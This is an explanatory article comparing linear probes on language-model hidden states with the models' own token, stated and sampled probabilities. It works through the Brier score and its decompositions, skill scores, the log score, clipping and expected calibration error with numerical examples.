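# Are linear probes better calibrated than a language model's own probabilities? Comparing them with the Brier score

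## What is a linear probe's probability, and what is it compared with?

A linear probe is a small classifier that researchers fit to the internal activity of a language model, the kind of neural network behind chat systems such as ChatGPT. The probe usually outputs a number between 0 and 1, which can be read as the probability that, for example, a statement is true or an answer from the model is correct. The language model also produces probabilities more directly. It computes one for every word it might write next, and it will write a percentage when a user asks how sure it is. These numbers often differ. A standard way to judge which deserves more trust is to compare them with actual outcomes using the Brier score, the average squared difference between probabilities and outcomes, where an outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not.

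### From a question to a hidden state

*Cognitive Dissonance* (2023), a study of disagreements between language models' outputs and their internal representations, gives the example "Is Sting a police officer?" The right answer is no, since Sting is a musician, but his old band was called the Police, which presumably makes the question harder for a system that learned from text.

A language model first splits the question into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer updates the vector at every position using the vectors at earlier positions, so the vector at the closing question mark comes to carry information about the whole question. The vector at a given layer and token position is called a *hidden state*, or activation, and papers usually write it as h. Each layer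 has a hidden state for every token, and the five fairly small models that Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026) studied in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* have between 24 and 36 layers.

After the last layer, the model converts the hidden state at the final position into a probability for each token in its vocabulary. In the Sting example, "yes" gets 0.70, "no" gets 0.20, and all other tokens share the remaining 0.10. For the same question, a linear probe on the model's hidden state gives "yes" a probability of 0.1, so the two methods favor opposite answers.

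### The probe

The formula behind the probe's number is short:

p = sigmoid(w·h + b)

Here w is a list of weights, one for each number in h, w·h is the weighted sum of those numbers, and b is a constant added to that sum. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), converts any number z to a value between 0 and 1. It gives 0.5 when z = 0 and values near 0 when z is large and negative. As a simplified example, suppose a hidden state has only two numbers, 1.2 and −0.5, with weights −1.5 and 0.4 and b = −0.2. The weighted sum is −2.0, and adding b makes it −2.2. The sigmoid of −2.2 is about 0.10, which is the probe's probability for "yes".

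To find the weights w and the constant b, a researcher runs the language model on many questions, stores the hidden states, labels each case true or false, and searches for the values that best predict the labels. The language model's own weights don't change. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) proposed the method for image-recognition networks and compared probes to thermometers placed at many points in a system, which measure it without changing it. Unlike a thermometer, which comes with its scale already marked, a probe gets its scale from the examples used to train it.

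The labels on those examples also determine what the probe's probability refers to. *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025) describes two probes on the same model's hidden states, one trained to predict the correct option and the other to predict the option the model chose. Both probes worked, the second often with an accuracy above 90%, but their predictions diverged. A probe therefore gives the probability of whatever its labels recorded, and probes trained on different labels can give different probabilities for the same hidden state.

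### The model's own probabilities

A probe's probability is mainly compared with the *token-level probability*, the probability the model assigns to particular next tokens, such as the 0.70 for "yes". This can be hard to interpret. *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2022) points out that a model's token probabilities are spread over the different ways of wording a claim, so each wording may get a low probability even when there is little doubt about the claim. One remedy is to show the model a proposed answer, ask whether it is correct, and take the probability of the token "True". *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) named this quantity P(True).

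A *stated probability* is a number the model writes, such as "85%", when a user asks how likely something is. Many papers call it verbalized confidence. Unlike a token-level probability, it requires no access to the model's internals or token probabilities. The term *output probability* covers both stated and token-level probabilities.

*Sample agreement* takes more computation. The researcher asks the model the same question several times, with some randomness in how it picks its words, and uses the share of answers that match the most common one as the probability. Seven matching answers out of ten give 0.7. The most common answer can still be wrong. If the model picked its reply to the Sting question according to its token probabilities, it would write "yes" about seven times in ten, and this false answer would get a probability of about 0.7.

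### What the probability is a probability of

A probability needs an event, and the literature on language models uses at least four.

One is that *a statement is true*. For example, "Sting is a police officer" is false regardless of which model is used or whether it answers anything.

The probability can also be that *a particular answer is correct*. In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe a model that was asked which British city was the first to be a European City of Culture, in 1990. The model answered York and stated a confidence of 85. A probe on the hidden state just before the answer gave 0.665. The right answer is Glasgow, so both numbers were too high, but both measured confidence in the same answer. For yes-or-no questions, it is easy to convert between the probability that a statement is true and the probability that an answer is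 correct. If the probability that Sting is a police officer is 0.1, then the answer "no" is correct with probability 0.9.

A probe can instead estimate the probability that *the model will usually answer this question correctly*. Kadavath and colleagues trained classifiers to estimate this probability, which they call P(IK), for "I know", and defined its true value as the share of a model's sampled answers that are correct. They describe P(IK) as concerning the model and P(True) as concerning the world, although they concede that a classifier might only be learning how hard a question is in general. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) also took hidden states at the end of the question, before the model began its answer. However, they switched off the randomness in the model's answers, so the model always gave the same reply to a question and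 was usually right exactly when that reply was right. With randomness switched on, a model that usually answers a question correctly can still give a wrong answer on a particular attempt.

The last is that *a future event will happen*. In *Forecast-Dojo* (2026), a set of environments for testing and training forecasting systems, the instructions are to give the probability that an event occurs, treating a stated forecast date as the present day. Nobody can score the forecast until the outcome is known.

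Probabilities from two sources are comparable only if they refer to the same event, and a mismatch is easy to miss. Suppose a model forecasts that a bill has a 20% chance of passing and therefore answers "no". A probe that estimates whether the answer is correct might give 0.8. The two numbers agree, since both imply a 20% chance of passing, but scoring both against "the bill passed" would make them appear to disagree widely. The probes that Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) fitted to a forecasting model in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* do estimate whether a given forecast is correct. A similar mismatch can arise with prompts like one in *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* (2026), which asks for the probability of an event and then for the model's confidence *in that probability*. For a fair coin landing heads, the right replies would be 0.5 and something close to 1, and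 only the first is a forecast of heads.

A probability's squared error depends on whether it is compared with the correctness of a single answer or with the model's success rate over many answers. Suppose a model answers a question correctly in 70% of its attempts, and a source assigns 0.7 to every attempt. Compared with the success rate, the error is 0. Compared with individual answers, 0.7 is off by 0.3 when the answer is right and by 0.7 when it is wrong, so the average squared error is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *On Calibration of Large Language Models*, prove that the two squared errors always differ, on average, by exactly the variance in whether the model's answers are correct. They also drew 100 answers per question to check whether this matters in practice. Among trivia questions that a model had got wrong on a single try, its success rate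 over repeated tries ranged from 0 to 1.

Training a probe on labels for individual answers also doesn't guarantee that it can tell individual answers apart. Xi and colleagues trained theirs on such labels, but between a right and a wrong answer to the same question, it scored the right one higher only about 65% of the time for one model and 64% for the other, compared with 50% for guessing. Their probe mostly picked up which questions the model could answer.

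### Calibration and discrimination

When two sources give probabilities for the same event, one can be better than the other in calibration or in discrimination. *Calibration* is how closely the probabilities match frequencies. For example, about 70% of the claims that a calibrated source puts at 70% are true. *Discrimination* is how well the source's numbers separate true claims from false ones, regardless of the scale of the numbers.

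Calibration and discrimination can occur separately. Suppose 30 of 100 claims are true, so the *base rate*, the share of true cases in the set, is 30%. A forecaster who knows only the base rate gives every claim 30%. Her calibration is perfect, but she has no discrimination because true and false claims get the same number. A second forecaster gives 90% to every true claim and 80% to every false one. He separates them perfectly but is poorly calibrated, since none of the claims he gave 80% are true. Poor calibration is the easier problem to fix. Someone with a record of his past results could change his 90% to 100% and his 80% to 0%, but no adjustment to a constant 30% can show which claims are true.

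Probability estimates can be well calibrated and still discriminate poorly, or the reverse. Ghosh and colleagues compared a model's stated confidence, a probe and sample agreement on 842 questions with a base rate of about 28%. After adjustment to a probability scale, stated confidence had the smallest calibration error of the three but also the weakest discrimination, because it mostly stayed close to the base rate. It never rose above 0.50 in nine of the ten combinations of model and task. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) reports the opposite problem. Its probes ranked correct medical statements above incorrect ones, but their raw outputs differed from the observed frequencies by 0.34 on average.

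A source's calibration also depends on the set of cases. If the forecaster who always gives 30% moves to a set in which half the claims are true, her forecasts will be 20 points too low. Shifts of this size do occur. In the arithmetic tests of Lin and colleagues, GPT-3, an early large language model, had a median accuracy of 21% on the tasks that supplied the training examples and 65% on one of the evaluation sets.

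### Why compare them

The comparison matters in practice because people have to decide whether to rely on an answer. A clinic might let a model's reply through when its estimated probability of being correct exceeds 0.9 and send the rest to a doctor. Discrimination is enough to decide which replies the doctor should see first. But without calibration, the clinic can't tell from the threshold how many errors to expect among the replies it lets through. If the probe is better calibrated than the model's own probabilities, it may be worth getting access to the model's hidden states, which most commercial services do not expose.

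The other reason concerns the model's honesty. Lin and colleagues count a model as honest if it can communicate in natural language everything it represents internally. Probes have often done better than the model's own probabilities in direct comparisons, which looks like evidence that the model falls short of this standard. In the Sting question, for example, the hidden state would contain grounds for "no" while the output favours "yes". But the probe, unlike the output, has been fitted to labelled examples, and part of its advantage may come from that. Working out how much is harder than finding which source has the lower score.

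## What does the Brier score measure?

For a list of n claims, the formula is

Brier score = (1/n) Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

where pᵢ is the probability a source gives to claim i, and yᵢ is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. The claim "Sting is a police officer" is false, so the model's 0.70 adds 0.49 to the sum and the probe's 0.1 adds only 0.01. The best possible score is 0 and the worst is 1. A source that gives 0.5 to every claim scores 0.25 whatever the outcomes are.

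The Brier score comes from weather forecasting. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, Brier (1950), who worked at the U.S. Weather Bureau, worried that grading schemes gave forecasters a reason for "hedging", choosing the forecast that would earn a good grade over the one they believed. He wanted a score that removed that reason.

Brier's original formula adds up the squared errors for every category, including "no rain". A 70% forecast of rain is also a 30% forecast of no rain, and both are off by the same amount. With two categories, his score is therefore twice the binary one and runs from 0 to 2. The ten rain forecasts in his example scored 0.19, or 0.095 on the binary scale.

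With more than two categories, halving Brier's original score no longer gives the binary score. Suppose a model gives the four options of a multiple-choice question probabilities of 0.6, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, and the first option is correct. Brier's original formula gives 0.16 + 0.04 + 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.22. The binary formula, applied to the event "the model's preferred option is correct", gives 0.16. Scores from two papers are comparable only if both papers use the same version.

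### Why the honest probability scores best

Suppose a claim has probability q of being true and a source gives it probability p. The squared error is (1 − p)² with probability q, and p² with probability 1 − q. The expected score is then

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = p² − 2pq + q = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The term q(1 − q) doesn't depend on p, and (p − q)² is zero only when p = q. Any other p gives a worse expected score, so the Brier score is a *strictly proper scoring rule*. *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models* (Hoessly, 2025) points out that a forecast that is off by ε in either direction adds ε² to the expected score, whatever q is. An error of 10 percentage points adds 0.01, and an error of 30 adds 0.09.

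The squaring is essential. If the score were the plain distance between p and the outcome, a claim with q = 0.7 would have an expected score of 0.7 − 0.4p, which is lowest at p = 1, so a forecaster who believed 70% would do best to say 100%. Counting wrong answers doesn't work either, because 51% and 99% get the same score.

The claim about Sting is simply false, so it may seem odd to speak of its "true probability". For claims like this, q can instead stand for the share of true claims among those to which the source gives the same number. The algebra is the same, and it shows how much of a Brier score is due to miscalibration.

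### A lower score with worse calibration

Suppose three forecasters judge the same 100 claims, half of which are true. A gives every claim a 0.5 probability of being true. B gives 0.95 to 50 claims, 80% of which are true, and 0.05 to the other 50, 20% of which are true. C gives 0.7 to 50 claims, 70% of which are true, and 0.3 to the other 50, 30% of which are true.

A and C are perfectly calibrated, while B is overconfident by 15 points on every claim. Yet B has the lowest Brier score, 0.1825, compared with 0.21 for C and 0.25 for A.

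To see why, take all the claims to which a forecaster gives the same probability P, and let o be the share of them that are true. A share o of these claims has a squared error of (1 − P)², and the rest have P². This is the expression from the proof with o in place of q, so the average squared error in the group is

(P − o)² + o(1 − o)

The full Brier score is the average over all the groups, weighted by their size. *Calibeating* (2022), a study of how to improve on a given forecaster, calls the first part the calibration score and the second the refinement score.

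In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy split the second part further. The quantity o(1 − o) is the variance of the outcomes within a group. Variance within groups equals total variance minus variance between groups. If ō is the base rate, the total is ō(1 − ō), and the variance between groups is the average of (o − ō)². So

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

*Reliability* is the average of (P − o)². Despite its name, it measures miscalibration, so a lower value is better. *Resolution* is the average of (o − ō)², which is large when the forecaster's groups have very different shares of true claims. *Uncertainty* is ō(1 − ō), which depends only on the claims.

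| Forecaster | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (always 0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| B (0.95 or 0.05) | 0.0225 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.1825 |
| C (0.7 or 0.3) | 0 | 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.21 |

Overconfidence adds 0.0225 to B's Brier score, but B separates true claims from false ones better than C does, which lowers its score by more than that. A lower Brier score alone therefore doesn't show better calibration.

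Siegert's *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* obtains the same three terms by comparing scores. Replacing each of B's forecasts with the observed frequency (0.95 becomes 0.8 and 0.05 becomes 0.2) lowers the score from 0.1825 to 0.16. This improvement of 0.0225 is the reliability term. Resolution is the score of a constant base-rate forecast minus the recalibrated score, here 0.25 − 0.16 = 0.09.

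Recalibration cannot improve resolution, so no adjustment could help the earlier forecaster who gave every claim 30%. *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (Charpentier and Fernandes Machado, 2026) describes a case with two equally common kinds of event, one with a 90% chance of happening and the other with a 10% chance. A forecaster who says 0.5 every time scores 0.25, while one who says 0.9 for the first kind and 0.1 for the second scores 0.09. Ignoring the difference between the two kinds therefore raises the score by 0.16, where lower is better. Recalibration also can't recover useful information that a probe discards from the hidden state.

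C is perfectly calibrated but has a Brier score of 0.21, so scores between 0 and 1 can't be read as a scale of calibration. It is nevertheless common to read them that way. *Machine learning-based clinical prediction modeling* (2020), a guide for doctors, says that the score measures overall calibration and that lower values indicate better calibration. *An Entropic Metric for Measuring Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (2025) describes 0 as perfect calibration and 1 as complete miscalibration. It is right about those two endpoints, since a score of 0 requires certainty that is always right and a score of 1 requires certainty that is always wrong. Both works also mention that the score reflects more than calibration, which is hard to reconcile with their reading of it.

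Hoessly lists this reading among common misconceptions and illustrates the problem with a simulation. He drew true probabilities evenly between 0 and 1 for 1,000 cases and then distorted them to make forecasts. Raising every probability by 0.1 gave a median Brier score of 0.176, and so did moving each one up or down by 0.1 at random. But the two sets of forecasts differ greatly in calibration. When every probability is raised, events with a forecast of 0.6 happen about 50% of the time. When the shifts are random, about half of the events with that forecast have a true probability of 0.5 and half have 0.7, so about 60% happen. The randomly shifted forecasts are therefore calibrated except near 0 and 1, but they lose resolution.

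Brier checked calibration separately. In a series of 85 forecasts, it rained only about half the time when the forecaster had given rain a probability of 80% or more. He concluded that the forecaster should adjust his scale, but that a good match between forecasts and frequencies is not enough to show how useful the forecasts are.

### Bins and isotonic regression

Murphy's decomposition groups identical forecasts. This works for a person who uses only round numbers, or for a model that keeps stating 80% or 90%, but a probe can give every claim a different number. Each group then contains a single claim, so the group's observed frequency is 0 or 1. This makes the refinement term zero and the reliability term equal to the whole Brier score, even for a well-calibrated probe.

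The usual remedy is to put similar forecasts into bins, such as 0.6 to 0.8, and use the average forecast in each bin, but then the three terms no longer add up to the Brier score. Suppose a bin holds two forecasts, 0.6 for a false claim and 0.8 for a true one. Their average squared error is (0.36 + 0.04)/2 = 0.20. The bin's average forecast is 0.7 and half its claims are true, so the decomposition gives (0.7 − 0.5)² + 0.25 = 0.29. This is higher than 0.20 because averaging ignores that the true claim got the higher forecast.

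Stephenson, Coelho and Jolliffe, in *Two Extra Components in the Brier Score Decomposition*, showed that the missing part is the variance of the forecasts within each bin, minus twice their covariance with the outcomes. In the example, this is 0.01 − 0.10 = −0.09, which corrects the total from 0.29 to 0.20. Murphy's formula is guaranteed to be exact only when all the forecasts within each bin are equal, because both terms are then zero. In their 4,928 forecasts of sea surface temperature, the three usual terms added up to as much as 25% more than the actual Brier score when there were few bins.

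The choice of bins also affects how well calibrated forecasts appear. *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan, 2020) plots observed frequencies against 86 rain forecasts for Niamey, Niger. The plots look very different with 9, 10 and 11 bins.

Their alternative is *isotonic regression*, which derives the bins from the data. It assumes only that claims with higher forecasts are true at least as often as claims with lower ones. The procedure sorts the claims by forecast and starts with each claim in its own group. Wherever a group has a higher share of true claims than the next group up, it merges the two and uses their combined share. It repeats this until the share never falls from one group to the next.

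For example, suppose five claims have forecasts of 0.2, 0.3, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9, and outcomes of 0, 1, 0, 1 and 1. The second and third outcomes are in the wrong order, so the procedure merges those claims and gives both 0.5. The recalibrated forecasts are 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 1. The original forecasts have a Brier score of 0.198, the recalibrated ones score 0.10, and a constant forecast at the base rate of 0.6 scores 0.24. Dimitriadis and colleagues define three terms from these scores:

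- miscalibration = original − recalibrated = 0.098
- discrimination = base rate − recalibrated = 0.14
- uncertainty = base rate = 0.24

The original score is exactly miscalibration − discrimination + uncertainty, with no leftover terms.

These terms equal Murphy's when forecasts repeat and the observed frequencies never fall as the forecasts rise, as with A, B and C. They differ when higher forecasts go with lower frequencies. If someone assigns 0.7 to a group of claims of which 30% are true, and 0.3 to an equally large group of which 70% are true, Murphy's resolution is 0.04 because the two groups' frequencies differ. Isotonic regression merges them into one group at 0.5 and gives a discrimination of zero.

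The miscalibration term can still be too high in a small sample, because the procedure fits the recalibrated forecasts to the same outcomes it uses to score them and so counts some chance patterns as miscalibration. The five-claim example is an extreme case, but even a well-calibrated source will usually have a miscalibration term slightly above zero. To reduce this problem, Charpentier and Fernandes Machado recommend fitting the recalibration on separate data.

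The Niamey forecasts show the reverse of the comparison between B and C. The ensemble system of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, which combines 52 forecasts, scored 0.266, worse than the 0.234 of a simpler reference forecast based on climate records. The ensemble had better discrimination (0.044 against 0.032) but much higher miscalibration (0.066 against 0.022). Recalibrating both forecasts would have put the ensemble ahead, at 0.200 against 0.212.

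### Base rates and the skill score

A Brier score is hard to interpret without something to compare it with. One common benchmark is the *base-rate forecast*, which gives every claim a probability equal to the base rate, q. Its Brier score is q(1 − q), the uncertainty term, and no other constant forecast scores lower. This score is 0.25 when half the claims are true, but only 0.09 when 10% or 90% are.

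The *Brier skill score* measures improvement over this benchmark:

skill = 1 − Brier score / q(1 − q)

Perfect forecasts have a skill of 1, and the base-rate forecast has a skill of 0. A therefore gets 0, B gets 0.27 and C gets 0.16. Skill can also be negative. At Niamey, the base-rate forecast scored 0.244, so the European ensemble's skill was about −0.09 despite its better discrimination.

The benchmark has an unfair advantage because it uses the exact base rate, which nobody knows until the outcomes are in. It rained on three of the ten occasions covered by Brier's rain forecasts. A constant forecast of 30% would have scored 0.21 on the binary scale, while a constant 20%, which a forecaster might have taken from climate records, would have scored 0.22.

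The benchmark can also be too easy to beat. Suppose a test is half simple arithmetic and half obscure trivia, and a model gets 90% of the arithmetic and 10% of the trivia right. A source that gives a probability of 0.9 for every arithmetic answer and 0.1 for every trivia answer has a Brier score of 0.09 and a skill of 0.64, although its probabilities don't separate right answers from wrong ones within either type. Siegert recommends a stronger reference forecast when the data have an obvious pattern. Here, that could be a separate base rate for each type of question.

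Raw Brier scores from different datasets are not comparable, because uncertainty depends on the base rate. GPT-3's accuracy is 21% on one arithmetic set and 65% on the other. A forecast that always predicts the model's accuracy scores about 0.17 on the first set and 0.23 on the second. The first score is lower, and so better, even though the forecast doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones on either set.

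Real differences between datasets can reverse a ranking. Hoessly simulated one model that gave everyone their true probability of smoking and another that overestimated everyone's risk of osteoporosis by 0.1. The first model had a median Brier score of 0.168, worse than the second model's 0.064. About 26% of people in the data smoked, while only 7% had osteoporosis, so osteoporosis was much easier to predict with a small squared error.

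Dividing by the base-rate score only partly removes the problem. The perfect smoking model would have a skill of only about 0.13, because most people's true risks were too close to the average to allow more. Two datasets in which half the claims are true can also differ in difficulty, since claims with true probabilities near 0.5 are harder to predict than claims with probabilities near 0 or 1. If we score a probe and a model's output probabilities on the same claims, the difficulty is the same for both, so their Brier scores differ only because of reliability and resolution.

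### The score a forecaster should expect

The forecasts alone also give a benchmark. By the formula in the proof, a forecaster whose probability p is correct has an expected squared error of p(1 − p). A calibrated forecaster should therefore expect a Brier score equal to the average of p(1 − p) over all the claims.

For C, the expected score is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, the same as the actual score. For B, it is 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475, but the actual score is 0.1825, almost four times as high. A score far above the expected one shows that the probabilities were too extreme for how often they were right. A score far below it shows underconfidence, which is also miscalibration. For example, someone who says 0.6 on claims that are 90% true has an expected score of 0.24 but an actual score of 0.18.

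Some difference will arise by chance. The statistician David Spiegelhalter turned the comparison into a test in 1986, dividing the gap between the actual and expected scores by its standard deviation. Under perfect calibration, with independent outcomes, the variance of the Brier score is

(1/n²) Σ (1 − 2pᵢ)² pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)

as calzone's *Spiegelhalter's Z-test*, a page in the documentation of a calibration software package, explains. For B's 100 claims, the standard deviation is about 0.02. The gap of 0.135 is almost seven times as large, so bad luck is not a plausible explanation. The test needs no bins, which makes it convenient for probes.

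However, the expected and actual scores can match even when the forecasts are not calibrated. A forecaster who always says 0.5 expects a score of 0.25 and gets it, even if 90% of the claims are true. Overconfidence and underconfidence can also cancel out. Suppose a forecaster says 0.9 on claims that are 80% true and 0.7 on an equal number that are 90% true. The expected and actual scores are both 0.15, although neither group of forecasts is calibrated.

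## When do other scores give a different verdict from the Brier score?

By the Brier score, forecaster B, who says 0.95 or 0.05 and is overconfident by 15 points, beats C, who says 0.7 or 0.3 and is perfectly calibrated. Another common score, the *log score*, reverses this order. It is the average negative logarithm of the probability that a source gave to what actually happened:

Log score = −(1/n) Σ [yᵢ ln pᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) ln(1 − pᵢ)]

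The best possible log score is 0, and a forecaster who always says 0.5 gets ln 2, or about 0.693. Machine-learning papers also call this score log loss, cross-entropy or negative log-likelihood. Some papers leave out the minus sign, so higher is better.

When B's forecast is 0.95, the log score is 0.051 if the claim is true, which happens 80% of the time, and 2.996 if it is false. The forecasts of 0.05 give the same average by symmetry, so B's average log score is 0.8 × 0.051 + 0.2 × 2.996 = 0.640. C's is 0.7 × 0.357 + 0.3 × 1.204 = 0.611, which is better.

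The log score is strictly proper, like the Brier score, so the disagreement doesn't arise because one of them rewards dishonesty. If a claim has probability q of being true, the expected log score of a forecast p is −q ln p − (1 − q) ln(1 − p). Its slope with respect to p is (p − q)/(p(1 − p)), which is negative below q and positive above it, so the expected score is lowest at p = q.

The log and Brier scores rank B and C differently because they penalize miscalibration differently. *V-ECE* (Berta, Braun and colleagues, 2026) explains that any proper score splits into a calibration part and the score that would remain after perfect recalibration. Recalibrating B's forecasts to 0.8 and 0.2 would lower its log score to 0.500, so overconfidence adds 0.140. B's better separation of true and false claims lowers its log score relative to C's by only 0.111, the gap between 0.500 and C's 0.611. On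 the Brier scale, the same overconfidence adds 0.0225 and the better separation lowers the score by 0.05.

### The price of a confident error

If a claim is false, a forecast of 0.95 gets a Brier penalty of 0.90 and a log penalty of 3.0. A forecast of 0.999 gets penalties of 0.998 and 6.9. The Brier penalty never exceeds 1, but the log penalty grows without limit as the forecast approaches certainty, so a few confident errors can dominate a log score. *Evolving with Open Worlds* (2026), a study of forecasting systems, also reports a system's average confidence when it is wrong, to make such errors visible.

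The slopes of the two expected scores show the same difference. The Brier score's slope is 2(p − q), so it depends only on the error, p − q. The log score's slope also has p(1 − p) in the denominator, so for the same error it is about five times as steep at p = 0.95 as at p = 0.5.

The more appropriate score depends on how people will use the probabilities. The Brier score suits cases where the threshold for acting is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. The log score gives more weight to thresholds near 0 and 1. For example, a clinic that releases a model's replies only when the probability is above 0.999 would withhold a reply at 0.99 and release one at 0.9999, but the difference between those probabilities barely affects the Brier score.

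The Brier score and the log score often rank models differently when the margins are small. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) tested several versions of a language model on 965 questions about news events. The version with the best Brier score (0.1648) had a log score of 0.5185, while another had a slightly worse Brier score (0.1653) but a better log score (0.5132). The researchers tested the Brier differences for significance only against the original model, so we can't conclude from these figures that either version is better than the other.

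The *spherical score* is also strictly proper. It divides the probability given to the actual outcome by √(p² + (1 − p)²), and higher scores are better. Its penalty is bounded, like the Brier score's, and it also ranks B ahead of C, by 0.809 to 0.762.

### Forecasts of exactly 0 or 1

A source that gives probability 1 to a false claim has an infinite log score, however good its other forecasts are. This mostly affects the model's own probabilities. A probe's sigmoid output never reaches exactly 0 or 1, apart from rounding, but a model can easily write "100%". Measuring the model's confidence by agreement between sampled answers also gives a probability of 1 when all ten out of ten answers match.

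The usual remedy is *clipping*, which replaces forecasts below a small value ε with ε and forecasts above 1 − ε with 1 − ε. The choice of ε can decide which forecaster gets the better score. Suppose a model assigns probability 1 to each of 100 answers, of which 98 are correct, and a probe assigns 0.9 to each. The probe's log score is 0.149. The model's is 0.139 with ε = 0.001, which is better than the probe's, but 0.184 with ε = 0.0001, which is worse. The Brier score needs no clipping, and it is 0.020 for the model and 0.026 for the probe.

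Turtel and colleagues clip probabilities at 0.001, which limits the log score's penalty for one forecast to about 6.9. They note that this penalizes overconfidence less than the unclipped score would. *Forecast-Dojo* also uses 0.001, but as a floor on the probability assigned to the actual outcome.

*AlphaBet* (2026), a study of training forecasting models, gives a counterexample showing that a floor of this kind makes the log score improper. Suppose an event has a probability of 0.0005. If it happens, forecasts of 0 and 0.0005 get the same penalty, because the floor raises both to 0.001. If it doesn't happen, the forecast of 0 gets no penalty and the forecast of 0.0005 gets a small one. A forecaster therefore expects a better score from reporting 0 than from reporting the true probability. Clipping at both ends removes this incentive, but it does so by giving 0 and 0.0005 the same score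 whether or not the event happens. Both problems have only a tiny effect on the score. The penalty for confident errors matters more, because it depends on an arbitrary choice of ε. A comparison should therefore use the same ε for both sources and check whether another value changes the winner.

### Expected calibration error

Both the Brier and log scores mix calibration with discrimination. The *expected calibration error* (ECE) tries to measure calibration alone. It sorts the forecasts into bins and averages the gap between forecast and frequency:

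ECE = Σ (n_b/n) |o_b − P_b|

where n_b is the number of claims in bin b, o_b is the share of them that are true, and P_b is their average forecast. B has an ECE of 0.15. C has an ECE of 0, but so does A, who says 0.5 about everything.

A's result shows why ECE is not a proper scoring rule. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out that a forecaster who always states the base rate gets an ECE of zero, even if they know much more. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) uses the example of a conclave of 100 cardinals and a dataset with one question per cardinal, asking whether he will become pope. Someone who answers 1% every time has an ECE of 0 and a Brier score of 0.0099. Someone who gives the eventual pope 30% and divides the other 70% equally among the rest has half the Brier score, but an ECE of 0.014.

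ECE can also be low because a model is usually right. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) warns about this for models that are always highly confident. For example, a model that is correct 95% of the time and assigns 100% confidence to every answer has an ECE of 0.05, although its confidence does not help identify which answers are wrong.

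The result also depends on the bins. Errors in opposite directions can cancel within a bin, as *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) mentions. Suppose a source assigns a probability of 0.62 to a set of claims of which 50% are true, and 0.78 to an equally large set of which 90% are true. Both forecasts are off by 12 points, in opposite directions. But in a bin from 0.6 to 0.8, the average forecast and the observed frequency are both 0.70, so the ECE is zero.

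Bins can have equal widths or hold equal numbers of forecasts, and the two kinds can give different results for the same forecasts. *Thinking Out Loud* (2025), a study of confidence in reasoning models, reports both. Changing the number of bins can also reverse a ranking. In a comparison of image classifiers in *Truthful Calibration Errors for Multi-Class Prediction* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2025), the relationship between calibration error and predictive quality reversed when the number of bins changed from 5 to 2,000.

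In small samples, ECE is usually too high for well-calibrated sources, because it uses absolute values, so chance deviations in either direction count as error. If we tested C on another 100 claims with the same true probabilities, its ECE would be about 0.05 on average, even though C is perfectly calibrated. With 1,000 claims, it would be about 0.016.

This bias is larger when forecasts are spread over more bins. In an example from Lu and colleagues, the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. With 100 claims and ten bins, a forecaster who reports the true probabilities has an expected ECE of about 0.10, while one who always reports 0.5 has an expected ECE of about 0.03. A probe whose outputs cover the whole range can therefore appear worse calibrated than a model that repeatedly outputs 90%, even if both are perfectly calibrated.

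### Measuring calibration without fixed bins

*Truthfulness of Calibration Measures* (2024) formalized the requirement that a measure should not reward forecasters for departing from the true probabilities. Hartline, Hu and Wu (2025) show in *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* that existing measures fell far short of this requirement. On all the measures they examined, replacing every forecast with the average forecast never increases the error, whatever the outcomes are.

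Their alternative cuts the range from 0 to 1 at a random point. It sums the errors (forecast minus outcome) separately for forecasts below and above the cut, then adds the squares of the two sums and divides by n². The final measure is the average over all possible cuts. If a forecaster reports the true probabilities, only chance variation in the outcomes contributes to the average score. That contribution is the same for every set of forecasts, so reporting other probabilities can't improve the score on average.

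Chatterjee and Barber (2026), in *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration*, measure calibration without bins. They sort the claims by forecast, multiply each claim's error by the next claim's error, add up the products and divide by the number of claims. If the forecasts are calibrated, neighbouring errors are independent and average zero, so their products also average zero. If the forecasts in some region are all 15 points too high, the products there average 0.15² = 0.0225. The measure estimates the reliability term of the Brier score without the upward bias of binning.

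The measure also gives a test of calibration. Multiplied by √n and divided by the square root of the average of p²(1 − p)², it follows a standard normal distribution in large samples if the forecasts are calibrated. A value above about 1.64 is evidence of miscalibration at the 5% level. If 100 claims all get a forecast of 0.5 and 90% of them are true, the value is about 6.3 when we put the tied forecasts in random order, whereas Spiegelhalter's test cannot detect the error.

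No method can guarantee an accurate estimate for every pattern of miscalibration, however large the sample. Chatterjee and Barber's measure can be too low if the true frequencies alternate rapidly between above and below the forecasts, because neighbouring errors then have opposite signs.

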